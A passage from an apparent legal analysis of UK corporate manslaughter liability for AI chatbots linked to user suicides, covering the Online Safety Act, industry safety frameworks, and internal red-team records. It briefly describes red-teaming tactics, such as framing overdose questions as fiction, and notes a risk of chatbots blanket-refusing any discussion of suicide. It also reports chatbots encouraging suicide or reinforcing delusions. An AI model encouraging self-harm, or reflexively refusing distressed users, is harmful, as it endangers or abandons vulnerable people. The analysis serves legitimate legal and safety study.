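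It also does not apply to the duty of care on which a manslaughter charge depends. The heading to Part 3 of the OSA describes its requirements as "duties of care", but the 2007 Act requires a duty owed under the law of negligence. A provider can satisfy Ofcom without taking reasonable care to protect a particular user's life.

In negligence, the company could rely on the code as the employers did in *Baker*. The prosecution would reply that Lord Dyson's exception for codes that have not kept up with technology applies, because this code was written for platforms and search engines. Even so, jurors would find it hard to convict a company that followed every relevant measure and had no sign that the measures were failing. But if the company's own records showed that its chatbot was still encouraging people to kill themselves, the code would give it little protection.

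The codes may also demand less than the OSA allows. Sir Jeremy Wright, who was the minister responsible for the 2019 plans that led to the Act, told a House of Lords inquiry in November 2026 that the Act permits more action than Ofcom is prepared to take (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, transcript, 2026). Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work helped to shape the Act, observed that the codes concentrate on takedown systems and age checks, which Parliament had specifically mentioned. If they are right, section 49 lets providers meet their OSA duties by following rather cautious recommendations, but a jury would not have to be so cautious in deciding what it could reasonably expect of a company.

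### Which chatbots the OSA covers

Many chatbots fall outside the OSA altogether. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not regulate a chatbot that meets all of these conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot, and not with other users;
- it does not search more than one website or database when it replies;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

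A companion app with no search tool and no way to share content can easily meet all three. But other apps let people publish chatbots for others to use. Ofcom told providers in an open letter in November 2024 that it regards the output of those chatbots as user-generated content, which the OSA does cover.

Even when a service is within the Act, some of its chatbot's replies may not be. Ofcom explains in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) that the duties on illegal content and children's safety apply to AI-generated content only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results. Suppose a suicidal user asks a chatbot about overdoses, and it searches the web to answer. The Act covers that reply. If they then spend two hours discussing whether the user should go on living, and the chatbot relies only on its underlying model, those replies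 are probably outside the Act, although they would usually matter far more to the prosecution.

In *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, the law firm Taylor Wessing also questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider itself controls triggers the safety duties at all, even on a social media platform.

Ofcom ran into these limits in January 2026, after reports that people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to create sexualised images of real people, including children, and share them on X. It opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, but was considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. In October Ofcom narrowed the X investigation to the duties on illegal content, and had not yet published even provisional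 findings. Its decision will concern images rather than conversations, but may show how carefully Ofcom expects a company to assess a chatbot before adding it to a platform.

### The power to bring in more chatbots

In April 2026, Parliament gave ministers a way to close the gap. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) inserted section 216A into the OSA. It lets ministers amend any provision of the OSA, except its definition of harm, to reduce the risks to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Priority offences are the crimes listed in the OSA that providers must do most to keep off their services. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content.

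Ministers could use the power to impose the duties in sections 9 and 10 on chatbot providers, exempt some kinds of service, and authorise Ofcom to write codes for the rest. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft. The regulations can cover services run from abroad if they have links with the UK, which would avoid the doubt about whether HSWA applies to American providers.

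On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power, closing on 26 January 2027, and promised regulations later that year (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Providers would have to assess how likely their chatbots are to produce illegal content and act to make it less likely. Ofcom could fine a provider that failed to do this up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

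Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is consulting on how, not whether, to close the gap, and that it proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's oversight. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) mentions targeted exemptions and describes separate plans to ban sexual chatbot interactions with under-18s and require breaks in their use.

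A code for standalone chatbots could take much longer than the regulations. Under the OSA's usual procedure, Ofcom must consult on a draft and send it to the minister, who lays it before Parliament. Either House then has 40 days to reject it. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) dates Royal Assent to 26 October 2023, almost 17 months before the first illegal content duties took effect. A similar delay after regulations made in 2027 would mean no chatbot code until 2028 or later.

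Before then, the consultation could itself affect the expected standard. Since 8 December 2026, any company offering a standalone chatbot in Britain has had public notice that the government intends to make it assess and reduce the risk of content encouraging suicide. The judge in *Baker* gave average employers about two years to act after the 1987 consultation paper. A court might allow less time for a cheap safeguard against death than for a programme of ear protection against slight hearing loss.

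### Ministers, Baroness Kidron and other critics

Ian Murray, the online safety minister, argues that families "should have the same protection from illegal content wherever it is". The government also points out that chatbots talk to people in private, often for hours, so parents and regulators find it hard to notice harm.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who founded the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, thinks the new power is both too broad and too weak. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, she objected that it did not define a chatbot, did nothing about enforcement and dealt only with illegal content. Officials had told her that they meant to narrow the scope later and that they could not guarantee which services the final rules would cover. She criticised the government for letting "one person in one department" rewrite rules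 that Parliament had spent years debating. The minister replied that consultation would help the government get the rules right, and that peers could reject the regulations.

Other critics worry that the OSA already goes too far. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, lists complaints about its unclear scope, its effect on privacy and the unnecessary removal of content. These concern the Act in general, but the last two also apply to chatbots. A provider cannot detect a suicidal message unless some system analyses private conversations. A provider afraid of fines might also make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, which could leave someone with nobody to talk to.

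Those drawbacks would also matter in a manslaughter trial. A company that let its chatbot keep talking to users about suicide could argue that it had weighed the danger of abandoning them. Jurors would be more likely to believe this if the company had written down its reasoning and tested the result before anyone died.

### The chatbot offence that Parliament dropped

Kidron wanted Parliament to create criminal offences instead of waiting for regulations. In March 2026 peers voted to add chatbot offences to the Crime and Policing Bill. One amendment in her set dealt with terrorism, national security and public safety. It would have made it a crime to:

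- supply a chatbot that produced certain content, such as tactics for a terrorist attack;
- supply a chatbot without assessing the risk that it would produce such content;
- identify such a risk but make the chatbot public without taking steps to manage it.

The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. Kidron told peers about Sewell, who died by suicide after he became attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, had come to Parliament earlier that month to talk about his death.

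The House of Commons rejected the amendments. The government instead offered to report on its progress towards regulations, which Kidron called "process, not action" in the April debate published by Parallel Parliament. On 16 April she asked the Lords to insist on the offences, but peers refused by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The government's offer became section 249 of the Act, which requires ministers to report by 31 December 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations first.

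Sections 248 and 249 of the Act, which deal with AI and the OSA, contain only the power to make regulations and the duty to report. Some lawyers' summaries are misleading on this point. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the Act created an offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, which seems to describe the amendments that peers gave up. Other parts of the Act create AI offences, but Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* lists these as covering tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, so they would not help a jury judge a chatbot's replies to someone considering suicide.

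A similar offence covering suicide would have given jurors a clear benchmark, because it would have made it a crime for a company to release a chatbot without a risk assessment. After the April vote, a defence barrister could argue that Parliament had considered requiring such assessments and declined. But Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, had told peers that the disagreement was only about how best to deal with the harm, and the government now plans to require risk assessments through the OSA. In any case, a company can be negligent for failing to take precautions that no statute requires.

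### What the codes recommend on suicide and self-harm

Encouraging or assisting suicide is a priority offence under the Online Safety Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* records that the government added self-harm content to the list on 8 January 2026. Services covered by the Act must take proportionate measures to stop people encountering such content. They must also protect children from lawful content that promotes suicide or self-harm.

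Ofcom designed its recommended measures for services where people post or search for content, and some of the measures suit chatbots much better than others.

| Measure | On a platform or search engine | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis information | Large search engines show a helpline and sources of support when someone searches about suicide | Easy to adopt, but one notice may do little in a conversation lasting hours |
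| Moderation | Staff or software review suspected illegal posts and take them down quickly | A poor fit, because the user has read the reply before anyone can remove it |
| Reports and complaints | Users can report content, and the provider must respond | Useful, though a user in crisis may not complain and nobody else sees the conversation |
| Age checks | Services keep children away from suicide and self-harm content | Suitable, but no help to adults |
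| Governance | A named senior person answers for safety, and larger or riskier services watch for new kinds of harm | Suitable, and relevant to how senior managers ran the service |
| Sanctions on users | Services act against people who share or upload illegal content | Little use when the chatbot itself produced the content |

The governance measures would probably help a prosecutor most. If a company had nobody in charge of safety and nobody looking for new dangers, jurors could see the problem without understanding language models. Showing that a chatbot lacked a fast takedown system would prove very little.

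Automatic detection could be much more valuable for a chatbot than for a platform, because software can check a reply before the user sees it. But on 16 November 2026, when Ofcom announced its decisions on the 2025 proposals, the main measures it listed dealt with child sexual abuse, grooming and terrorism, and did not include the tools for detecting illegal suicide content. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology that can detect a wider range of harms. A company without such a tool could point out that Ofcom was still consulting. That argument would not help a company whose engineers had switched off a working detector to save money.

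It is also not always clear that a chatbot's reply is illegal. Encouraging suicide is a crime only if the person doing it intends to encourage or assist suicide, and a chatbot cannot commit a crime. For content produced by a bot, section 192 of the OSA directs providers to consider the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the bot. A company almost never intends its users to die, so even a reply urging someone to take an overdose might fall outside the definition of illegal content. Section 216A allows ministers to change the OSA's provisions on bots, so the new regulations could fix this. If they do not, the OSA could cover a standalone chatbot without its duties applying to the chatbot's most dangerous replies.

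### Lawful replies that put users in danger

A chatbot can also endanger someone without encouraging suicide. It might tell a lonely man every night that only it understands him, or agree with a woman who believes that her family is poisoning her. These replies are lawful, so the duties on illegal content do not apply. The duties to protect children cover some lawful content, but they focus on recognisable kinds of harmful material. A long series of affectionate messages may contain nothing that a moderator would remove, even if it has led a teenager to stop speaking to friends.

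The new power will not fill this gap, because section 216A is limited to illegal AI-generated content and priority offences. The codes also do not specify how a developer should test a model for these effects before release, or when a chatbot should stop playing a character, suggest a break or direct someone to a doctor. Kidron had warned peers that the new power did not address coercive control.

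The danger is fairly easy to see, however. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children and adults are turning to chatbots for companionship. A provider that promotes its chatbot as a friend would struggle to argue that emotional dependence was unforeseeable, but the prosecution would still have to show that the provider could have foreseen a risk to life.

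If someone died after months of lawful but harmful chatbot replies, the company would probably argue that Parliament had chosen to regulate only illegal content for adults, and that jurors should not impose a stricter rule. The argument has some force where a restriction would interfere with conversations that most adults value. It is much weaker where the company could have protected the user without restricting anyone else, for example by investigating a relative's repeated warnings that the chatbot was reinforcing the user's delusions. Parliament may have had good reasons not to ask Ofcom to police lawful conversations, but they do not excuse a company that ignored a specific danger to one of its users.

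## Industry safety frameworks and technical standards

Where neither health and safety law nor an Ofcom code covers the danger, prosecutors will look for the expected standard in documents that AI companies, standards bodies and foreign legislatures have written. None of these documents counts as health and safety guidance under section 8(5) of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, because no authority that enforces health and safety legislation issued them.

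The British government's involvement does not by itself bring an industry framework within section 8(5). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is labelled "Guidance" on the government's website, but the technology department that published it did not enforce health and safety law. An enforcing authority could bring an outside standard within the section by including it in its own guidance. For example, the MHRA could publish a manual telling makers of therapy chatbots to follow a particular international standard. Merely approving the standard would probably not be enough, because the authority must have "made or issued" the document.

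Otherwise jurors can consider these documents only under section 8(4), usually with the help of an expert witness. The CPS suggests that whether the organisation followed published guidance or "the recognised standards of the industry" may be relevant. A document should count as a recognised standard only if it deals with the kind of danger that killed the victim and careful companies do what it recommends. A pledge that twenty developers signed and none carried out is poor evidence of what to expect. Common practice is not conclusive, so a cheap and effective precaution could be better evidence even if only three developers take it.

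### Frontier safety frameworks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that leading developers would publish frameworks before the next summit, in France.

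The signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep the risk below them. The commitments are voluntary. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, and a typical one works like this:

1. The company chooses the dangers it will track, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon.
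2. For each danger it sets a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which the model would need stronger safeguards.
3. It tests its models against the thresholds, usually before release and sometimes during training.
4. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on its answers and tighter security for the model's files.
5. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company holds back the release or stops developing the model.

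All twelve frameworks provide for safeguards on released models and some form of accountability. But METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Seven commit the company to testing that tries to draw out everything a model can do, which matters because less thorough testing can make a dangerous model look safe.

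### The EU code and the management standards

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act binds developers that sell in the EU, whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

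That chapter requires developers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale risks before release and monitor them afterwards. METR quotes a measure that requires them to define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also report serious incidents, within ten days if their model may have caused a death. If a second user then died, a company that had filed such a report would find it hard to tell a British jury that it had known of no danger.

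ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards bodies, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must:

- adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what;
- assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible consequences for individuals and society;
- audit its own arrangements and have senior management review the results.

An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the standard does not prescribe how a chatbot should answer a suicidal user or how often it may answer wrongly. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for managing risk, and it may cover only part of the company's business. The certificate would help the defence most where the prosecution alleged that nobody was in charge of safety.

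The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists AI output that recommends self-harm and people's "emotional entanglement" with AI systems among the dangers. Neither document sets a minimum standard for compliance, but the profile makes it harder for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen either danger after that date.

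### American state laws and the Paris Call

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, made the voluntary framework a legal duty. The law covers developers that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. As METR's extracts show, these large frontier developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

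New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, from 2028. An auditor's report could become valuable evidence in Britain because the developer's own staff would not have written it.

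California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes some products, such as bots that only handle customer service. The operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An injured user can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on matters including how often they referred users to crisis services.

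These laws do not govern how a company treats users in Britain, but they can still show what is practicable. Suppose an American company runs its suicide protocol for users in California but switches it off for users in Britain, where no regulator requires it. It could not say that the protocol was impossible to build or too expensive to run, because it already runs it in California. It could defend itself by showing that it used a different but equally effective safeguard in Britain, but wanting to keep British users talking for longer would be a very poor reason for switching the protocol off.

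The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is a political declaration, so nobody can enforce it in court. In the text, published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclosing their models' known risks, keeping the means to shut models down, and working towards "a clear governance structure with defined responsibilities". They also recognise the importance of rigorous red-teaming and of reporting lines that protect their researchers. They promise independent testing only where "appropriate and proportionate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking teeth, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

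The British government's position took a day to become clear. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states, not including the UK, and said the declaration remained open to others. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) did not mention signing. The Dutch list, published the next day, names nine states, including the UK. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not.

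The Dumfries House Principles, an even newer British document, are vaguer. They grew out of a meeting that the King convened in September, and they call for prudence at the frontier and human accountability. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". A barrister could quote the principles in a closing speech, but they would not help jurors decide how much testing was enough.

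### Mass casualties and the single user

Most of these documents deal with a different kind of death from those now in litigation.

| Document | Who has to follow it | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | Nobody, unless a law such as SB 53 applies | Mass casualties or damage on a similar scale |
| EU code | Nobody has to sign, but the AI Act behind it is binding | Large-scale risks, with a duty to report even one death |
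| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose to adopt it | Any effect on people that the organisation identifies |
| NIST framework | Nobody | Any harm, including self-harm in the generative AI profile |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers, under California law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Large frontier developers, under New York and Illinois law from 2027 | Catastrophic risks, much as in SB 53 |
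| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, under California law | Suicide and self-harm by individual users |
| Paris Call | Signatories, as a political promise | Dangerous misuse and loss of control over AI |

METR lists the dangers that each of the twelve frameworks covers. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. No company's list includes suicide or self-harm. Google DeepMind's "Harmful Manipulation" and NVIDIA's "Persuasion and Manipulation" come closest, but DeepMind's category covers manipulation that causes harm on a severe scale. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

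A developer could therefore comply fully with its framework and still release a chatbot that helps a 15-year-old plan a suicide. Even many such deaths might not trigger these rules. If a fault contributed to 60 suicides over several years, SB 53 would probably not treat them as one incident, because each would have involved a separate conversation. A jury in a manslaughter trial could consider how the company ran the whole service, and 60 deaths linked to one fault would be powerful evidence.

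The prosecution can make only limited use of a company's failure to follow its safety framework when the framework covers a different risk from the one that caused the death. Suppose a company promised to test for biological weapons risks and skipped the tests, and a user of the same model then took her own life. The broken promise might suggest that the company was careless, but skipping those tests did not put her in danger, so it is not part of the breach that jurors must judge.

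The frameworks are more useful as evidence of what a company was able to do. A developer that has testers, a release committee and the power to delay a launch over biological weapons risks could have used them to check how its chatbot responds to people in crisis. The company might answer that its safety staff had limited time and that it was reasonable to put catastrophic risks first. That could justify less testing for self-harm risks, but it would be hard to accept as a reason for doing none, particularly once families had begun to report deaths.

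### Rules that do address self-harm

The rules most relevant to the deaths being litigated are in less prominent documents, the companies' usage policies. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm, and Anthropic's contain a similar ban. But these policies mainly restrict customers. A suicidal user who asks for help with a plan may be breaking them, but a jury would not think that this excused the company. The policies do show that the company knew people might use its product in this way.

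Documents that describe how a model should behave are more useful. In 2025, OpenAI expanded the self-harm section of its Model Spec to cover signs of delusion and mania, then added principles for users under 18. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, even if the business that built the app has restricted what they may discuss. But a model may not behave as these documents describe, so the prosecution would have to ask how the company checked whether it did.

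Companies have also published rules for teenagers' use of their chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 that can alert a parent if the system detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. Meta said in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, and to direct them to expert help instead. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults.

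Put together with SB 243 and a New York law on AI companions that took effect in November 2025, these rules agree on a few concrete measures:

- The chatbot should not encourage suicide or explain how to do it.
- The company should have some way of recognising that a user may be suicidal.
- A user who expresses suicidal thoughts should receive details of a crisis service.
- Children should have more protection than adults, or no access at all.

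There is little agreement beyond that. OpenAI may contact a parent, but SB 243 does not require it. Some companies try to estimate a user's age, while others rely mainly on what users tell them. There is no common rule on when a chatbot should end a conversation or how well it must perform after several hours of use. SB 243's three-hour break reminder is one of the few numerical standards similar to the 1.2-metre limit in the Cotswold case, but it applies only to children and protects against suicide much less than a wall support protects against falling earth.

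The short list could still matter a great deal at trial. If a large company's companion chatbot could not recognise a suicidal user and never mentioned a crisis service, an expert could say that two American states required more, that several competitors did more, and that the measures were well known. The company would then need a very good explanation. If the company had all four measures and the dispute was whether its detector should have caught a veiled remark, the same documents would do little to help the prosecution.

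SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and most of the companies' rules for teenagers date from the second half of 2025, so they are much weaker evidence of what jurors could reasonably expect of a chatbot released in 2023. However, NIST's profile and the companies' earlier bans on self-harm content show that the danger was known by 2024.

### Ratings of company practice

Several groups have compared what developers promise or do. The most recent detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey up to 3 June. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, drawing on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

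No major AI company scored above a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three companies' scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B− to F, with a median of D. Grades for current harms had the same range, with a median of C−.

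It would be a mistake for a prosecutor to tell the jury that the defendant had scored an F. The experts graded companies against absolute standards and chose for themselves how to weight each indicator, so the grades do not measure what a reasonable company does. One of the six areas, existential safety, has no bearing on how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager. Even "current harms" is a broad category, under which the reviewers raised the military use of AI. As eWeek points out, the scores also do not certify how safely particular models perform in use.

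The index's grades would also be difficult to use as evidence, because the institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential and the defence could not easily find out who had marked the company down or why. The prosecution would do better to call one of the reviewers as a witness or to use the underlying facts. For example, the index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Proof that the company had no such team would help a jury far more than a grade, provided that the missing staff would have worked on the danger that led to the death.

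*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used a finer scale, assessing twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and giving written reasons for each of its 780 judgements. The criteria come from established risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, because stakeholders may expect a similar level of assurance from AI companies. That ambition is reasonable for a technology that could cause a catastrophe, but it is a doubtful measure for a manslaughter trial over a companion chatbot, where jurors would have to decide whether anyone could reasonably have expected the chatbot's maker to work like an airline. The study also graded written frameworks, so a company could score well without following its own.

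Safety practice in the AI industry is still unsettled. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more organisations were adopting responsible AI policies, but that progress was uneven and slower than the spread of AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have put a durable replacement in place.

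An expert could not honestly tell a jury that the industry has one recognised standard for AI safety. However, jurors need a standard only for the failing that the prosecution alleges, and the evidence of agreement varies from one failing to another. There is strong evidence of agreement that developers should make somebody responsible for safety, test a model before release, watch for harm afterwards and direct suicidal users to help. ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and most of the developers' own documents support the first three in some form, and the self-harm rules support the last. The evidence of agreement is weak on how many conversations to test, what failure rate to tolerate and when to warn a relative.

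A company that omitted one of the widely accepted basic precautions is therefore a plausible defendant. If it took them all, testing 5,000 conversations when a rival tested 50,000 would not make it one, unless other evidence showed that 5,000 was far too few.

### When a company breaks its own rules

An AI company's failure to follow its own written procedures could be some of the best evidence against it. A company's rule tends to prove that:

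- it knew about the danger, or it would not have written the rule;
- it thought the precaution was worth taking;
- it believed that the precaution was practicable, because it had planned to carry it out.

A company's own safety rule is written for that company, so there is no argument about whether jurors should expect a start-up to behave like Google. If senior managers approved the rule, their approval may also help to link them to the breach. If a company's policy required a specialist to approve any change to its suicide safeguards, and an executive removed a safeguard without asking the specialist, the prosecution could easily explain the breach to jurors.

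The defence has good answers in some cases. A company's promise is not the legal standard, and a cautious company may promise more than is reasonable to expect. If it misses its own ambitious target, it may still be doing more than most of its competitors. A rule may also be a bad one. If a psychiatrist had advised that a script made suicidal users feel rejected, staff who departed from it for that reason may have acted more carefully than staff who followed it.

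Some rules are so loose that a company can hardly break them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that it met certain conditions. A developer relying on a clause like this could follow its framework and still make an unreasonable decision.

The most serious objection is that if broken promises count against a company, a firm that promised a great deal may look worse in court than one that promised nothing. Lawyers would then advise their clients to publish less, and the public would lose both the promises and the information in them. The weakening of pause pledges shows that companies do revise inconvenient commitments, although the reported reasons concern competition rather than criminal liability.

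The standard depends on the danger and the available precautions, so a company cannot lower it by making no safety commitments. Suppose two companies run companion apps. The first promises that a trained person will review every report of self-harm within 24 hours, but in a busy week its staff take three days. The second promises nothing, and nobody reads the reports. If a user of each app dies, the prosecution can quote the first company's promise against it, but the second company's conduct falls much further below what anyone could reasonably expect. The judge in the first company's trial should tell the jury that missing a self-imposed deadline is not enough by itself to prove a gross breach.

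A company that publishes no safety rules cannot keep its competitors' rules out of court. If five rivals had published rules for dealing with suicidal users, the prosecution could use them to show that the danger was well known and that the precautions were practicable. Having no written rules also weakens the company's defence, because it has nothing to show that its staff made a considered choice. In the Maidstone trial, the trust's own guideline helped to defeat the charge.

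This does not remove the incentive entirely, because written rules make a case easier to investigate and explain, so prosecutors may be more likely to charge the company that wrote them. Requiring companies to publish is a better remedy than ignoring broken promises. SB 53 and SB 243 already require the companies they cover to publish something, though SB 53 does not require a framework to mention self-harm.

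If a company withdraws a safety promise before anyone dies, the old version remains evidence that its managers once recognised the danger and thought they could do something about it. The prosecution will want to know why they changed their minds. Research showing that the precaution did not work would be a good reason. An email showing that the company removed the promise to reduce its legal exposure, while leaving users in the same danger, would harm the defence more than the promise itself.

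## Red-team findings, warnings and company culture

An AI company may publish its safety framework, but it normally keeps most of its test results, complaints and launch discussions private. Jurors could learn more from those records than from the framework, because staff often write about a danger long before the company admits it in public.

### When culture comes in through section 8(4)

Section 8(3)(a) of the 2007 Act covers a company's culture only where it may have led to a breach of health and safety legislation. If no such legislation applies to a chatbot used at home, the prosecution has to rely on section 8(4) instead.

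The company would have a weak argument if it objected that Parliament deliberately tied culture to breaches of safety law, and that section 8(4) should not be used to avoid that limit. Under section 8(4), nothing else in the section prevents jurors from considering what they think relevant. Section 8(3) is also optional, so jurors can give culture as much or as little weight as they see fit under either provision.

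The difference matters more when the lawyers argue about what evidence the jury may hear. Section 8 does not replace the ordinary rules of evidence, and a judge can exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair. Where the company broke safety law, the prosecution can point out that Parliament considered culture relevant. Otherwise, it has to explain how the company's attitude contributed to the breach. Paying managers bonuses based on how long users kept chatting would help explain why the chatbot never suggested a break to someone in distress, but it would do much less to explain a faulty age check.

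The CPS tells prosecutors that failings unrelated to the death may be relevant "insofar as they show a poor attitude to health and safety". The defence would cite the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which restricts evidence of a defendant's misconduct on other occasions. A judge would probably admit evidence that the same managers had ignored earlier reports about suicidal users, but evidence that another department had been careless with customers' credit card details would add little except prejudice.

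General remarks about culture have similar limits. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A prosecutor would want to quote that, but Leike was giving an overall opinion and was mainly worried about AI far more powerful than the chatbots of the time. He would be a much more useful witness if he could describe a particular decision about the product that contributed to the death.

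### What internal records can prove

Internal records can help to prove four things, and one document rarely proves them all:

- **Someone knew of the danger.** A complaint from a user who survived a suicide attempt is the chatbot equivalent of a near miss. It proves that the company received a warning, but not that anyone understood it or passed it on.
- **The danger was large.** A failure rate from a well-designed test is good evidence of this. One alarming transcript proves that a failure can happen, but not how often.
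- **A precaution was available.** A note that a fix has passed its tests and will take a week to install is strong evidence. A suggestion in a meeting that nobody tried out is much weaker.
- **Managers chose not to take it.** Emails or minutes may record the decision and the reason for it. Saving money before a launch is a bad reason, but a psychiatrist's advice that the fix would drive suicidal users away could be a good one.

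A company's internal findings don't prove what other companies would have done. Jurors might be horrified that a chatbot failed 9% of its company's self-harm tests, but competitors' chatbots might have failed 20%. The prosecution would still need expert evidence, published results from comparable products, or evidence of a precaution so cheap and effective that common practice hardly matters. Internal findings do affect the standard for the company itself, which may have to do more because of what it knows.

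A warning can also matter even if it never reached a senior manager. An executive who did not see a report cannot have decided to ignore it, but the prosecution could still criticise the company if it had no system for sending serious test failures to the people who approved launches.

### How developers test for self-harm

Red-teaming is open-ended, and testers keep changing their approach until something goes wrong. A tester might tell the chatbot that a question about overdoses is for a novel, or spend an hour pretending to be a lonely teenager. This produces examples of failures, but it cannot measure how common they are among ordinary users.

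An **evaluation** uses a fixed set of tests, so the company can compare one version of a model with the next. A self-harm evaluation might work like this:

1. Clinicians help to write scenarios. Some users state a plan openly, others only hint at one, and a few ask harmless questions, such as a student's question about suicide statistics.
2. The company decides what counts as a good reply. It might have to acknowledge the user's distress, withhold information about methods and suggest a crisis service.
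3. The model answers each scenario, often several times, because its replies vary. In longer tests, a second AI model plays the user.
4. People or another AI model grade the replies, and clinicians check a sample of the grades.
5. The company calculates the share of acceptable replies and decides whether to release the model, fix it or test it further.

Developers publish some of the results in system cards, which are documents describing how a model behaved in tests before its release. In December 2025 Anthropic published these rates of appropriate responses for two of its Claude models:

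| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single message that shows clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| A simulated conversation with several exchanges | 56% | 86% |
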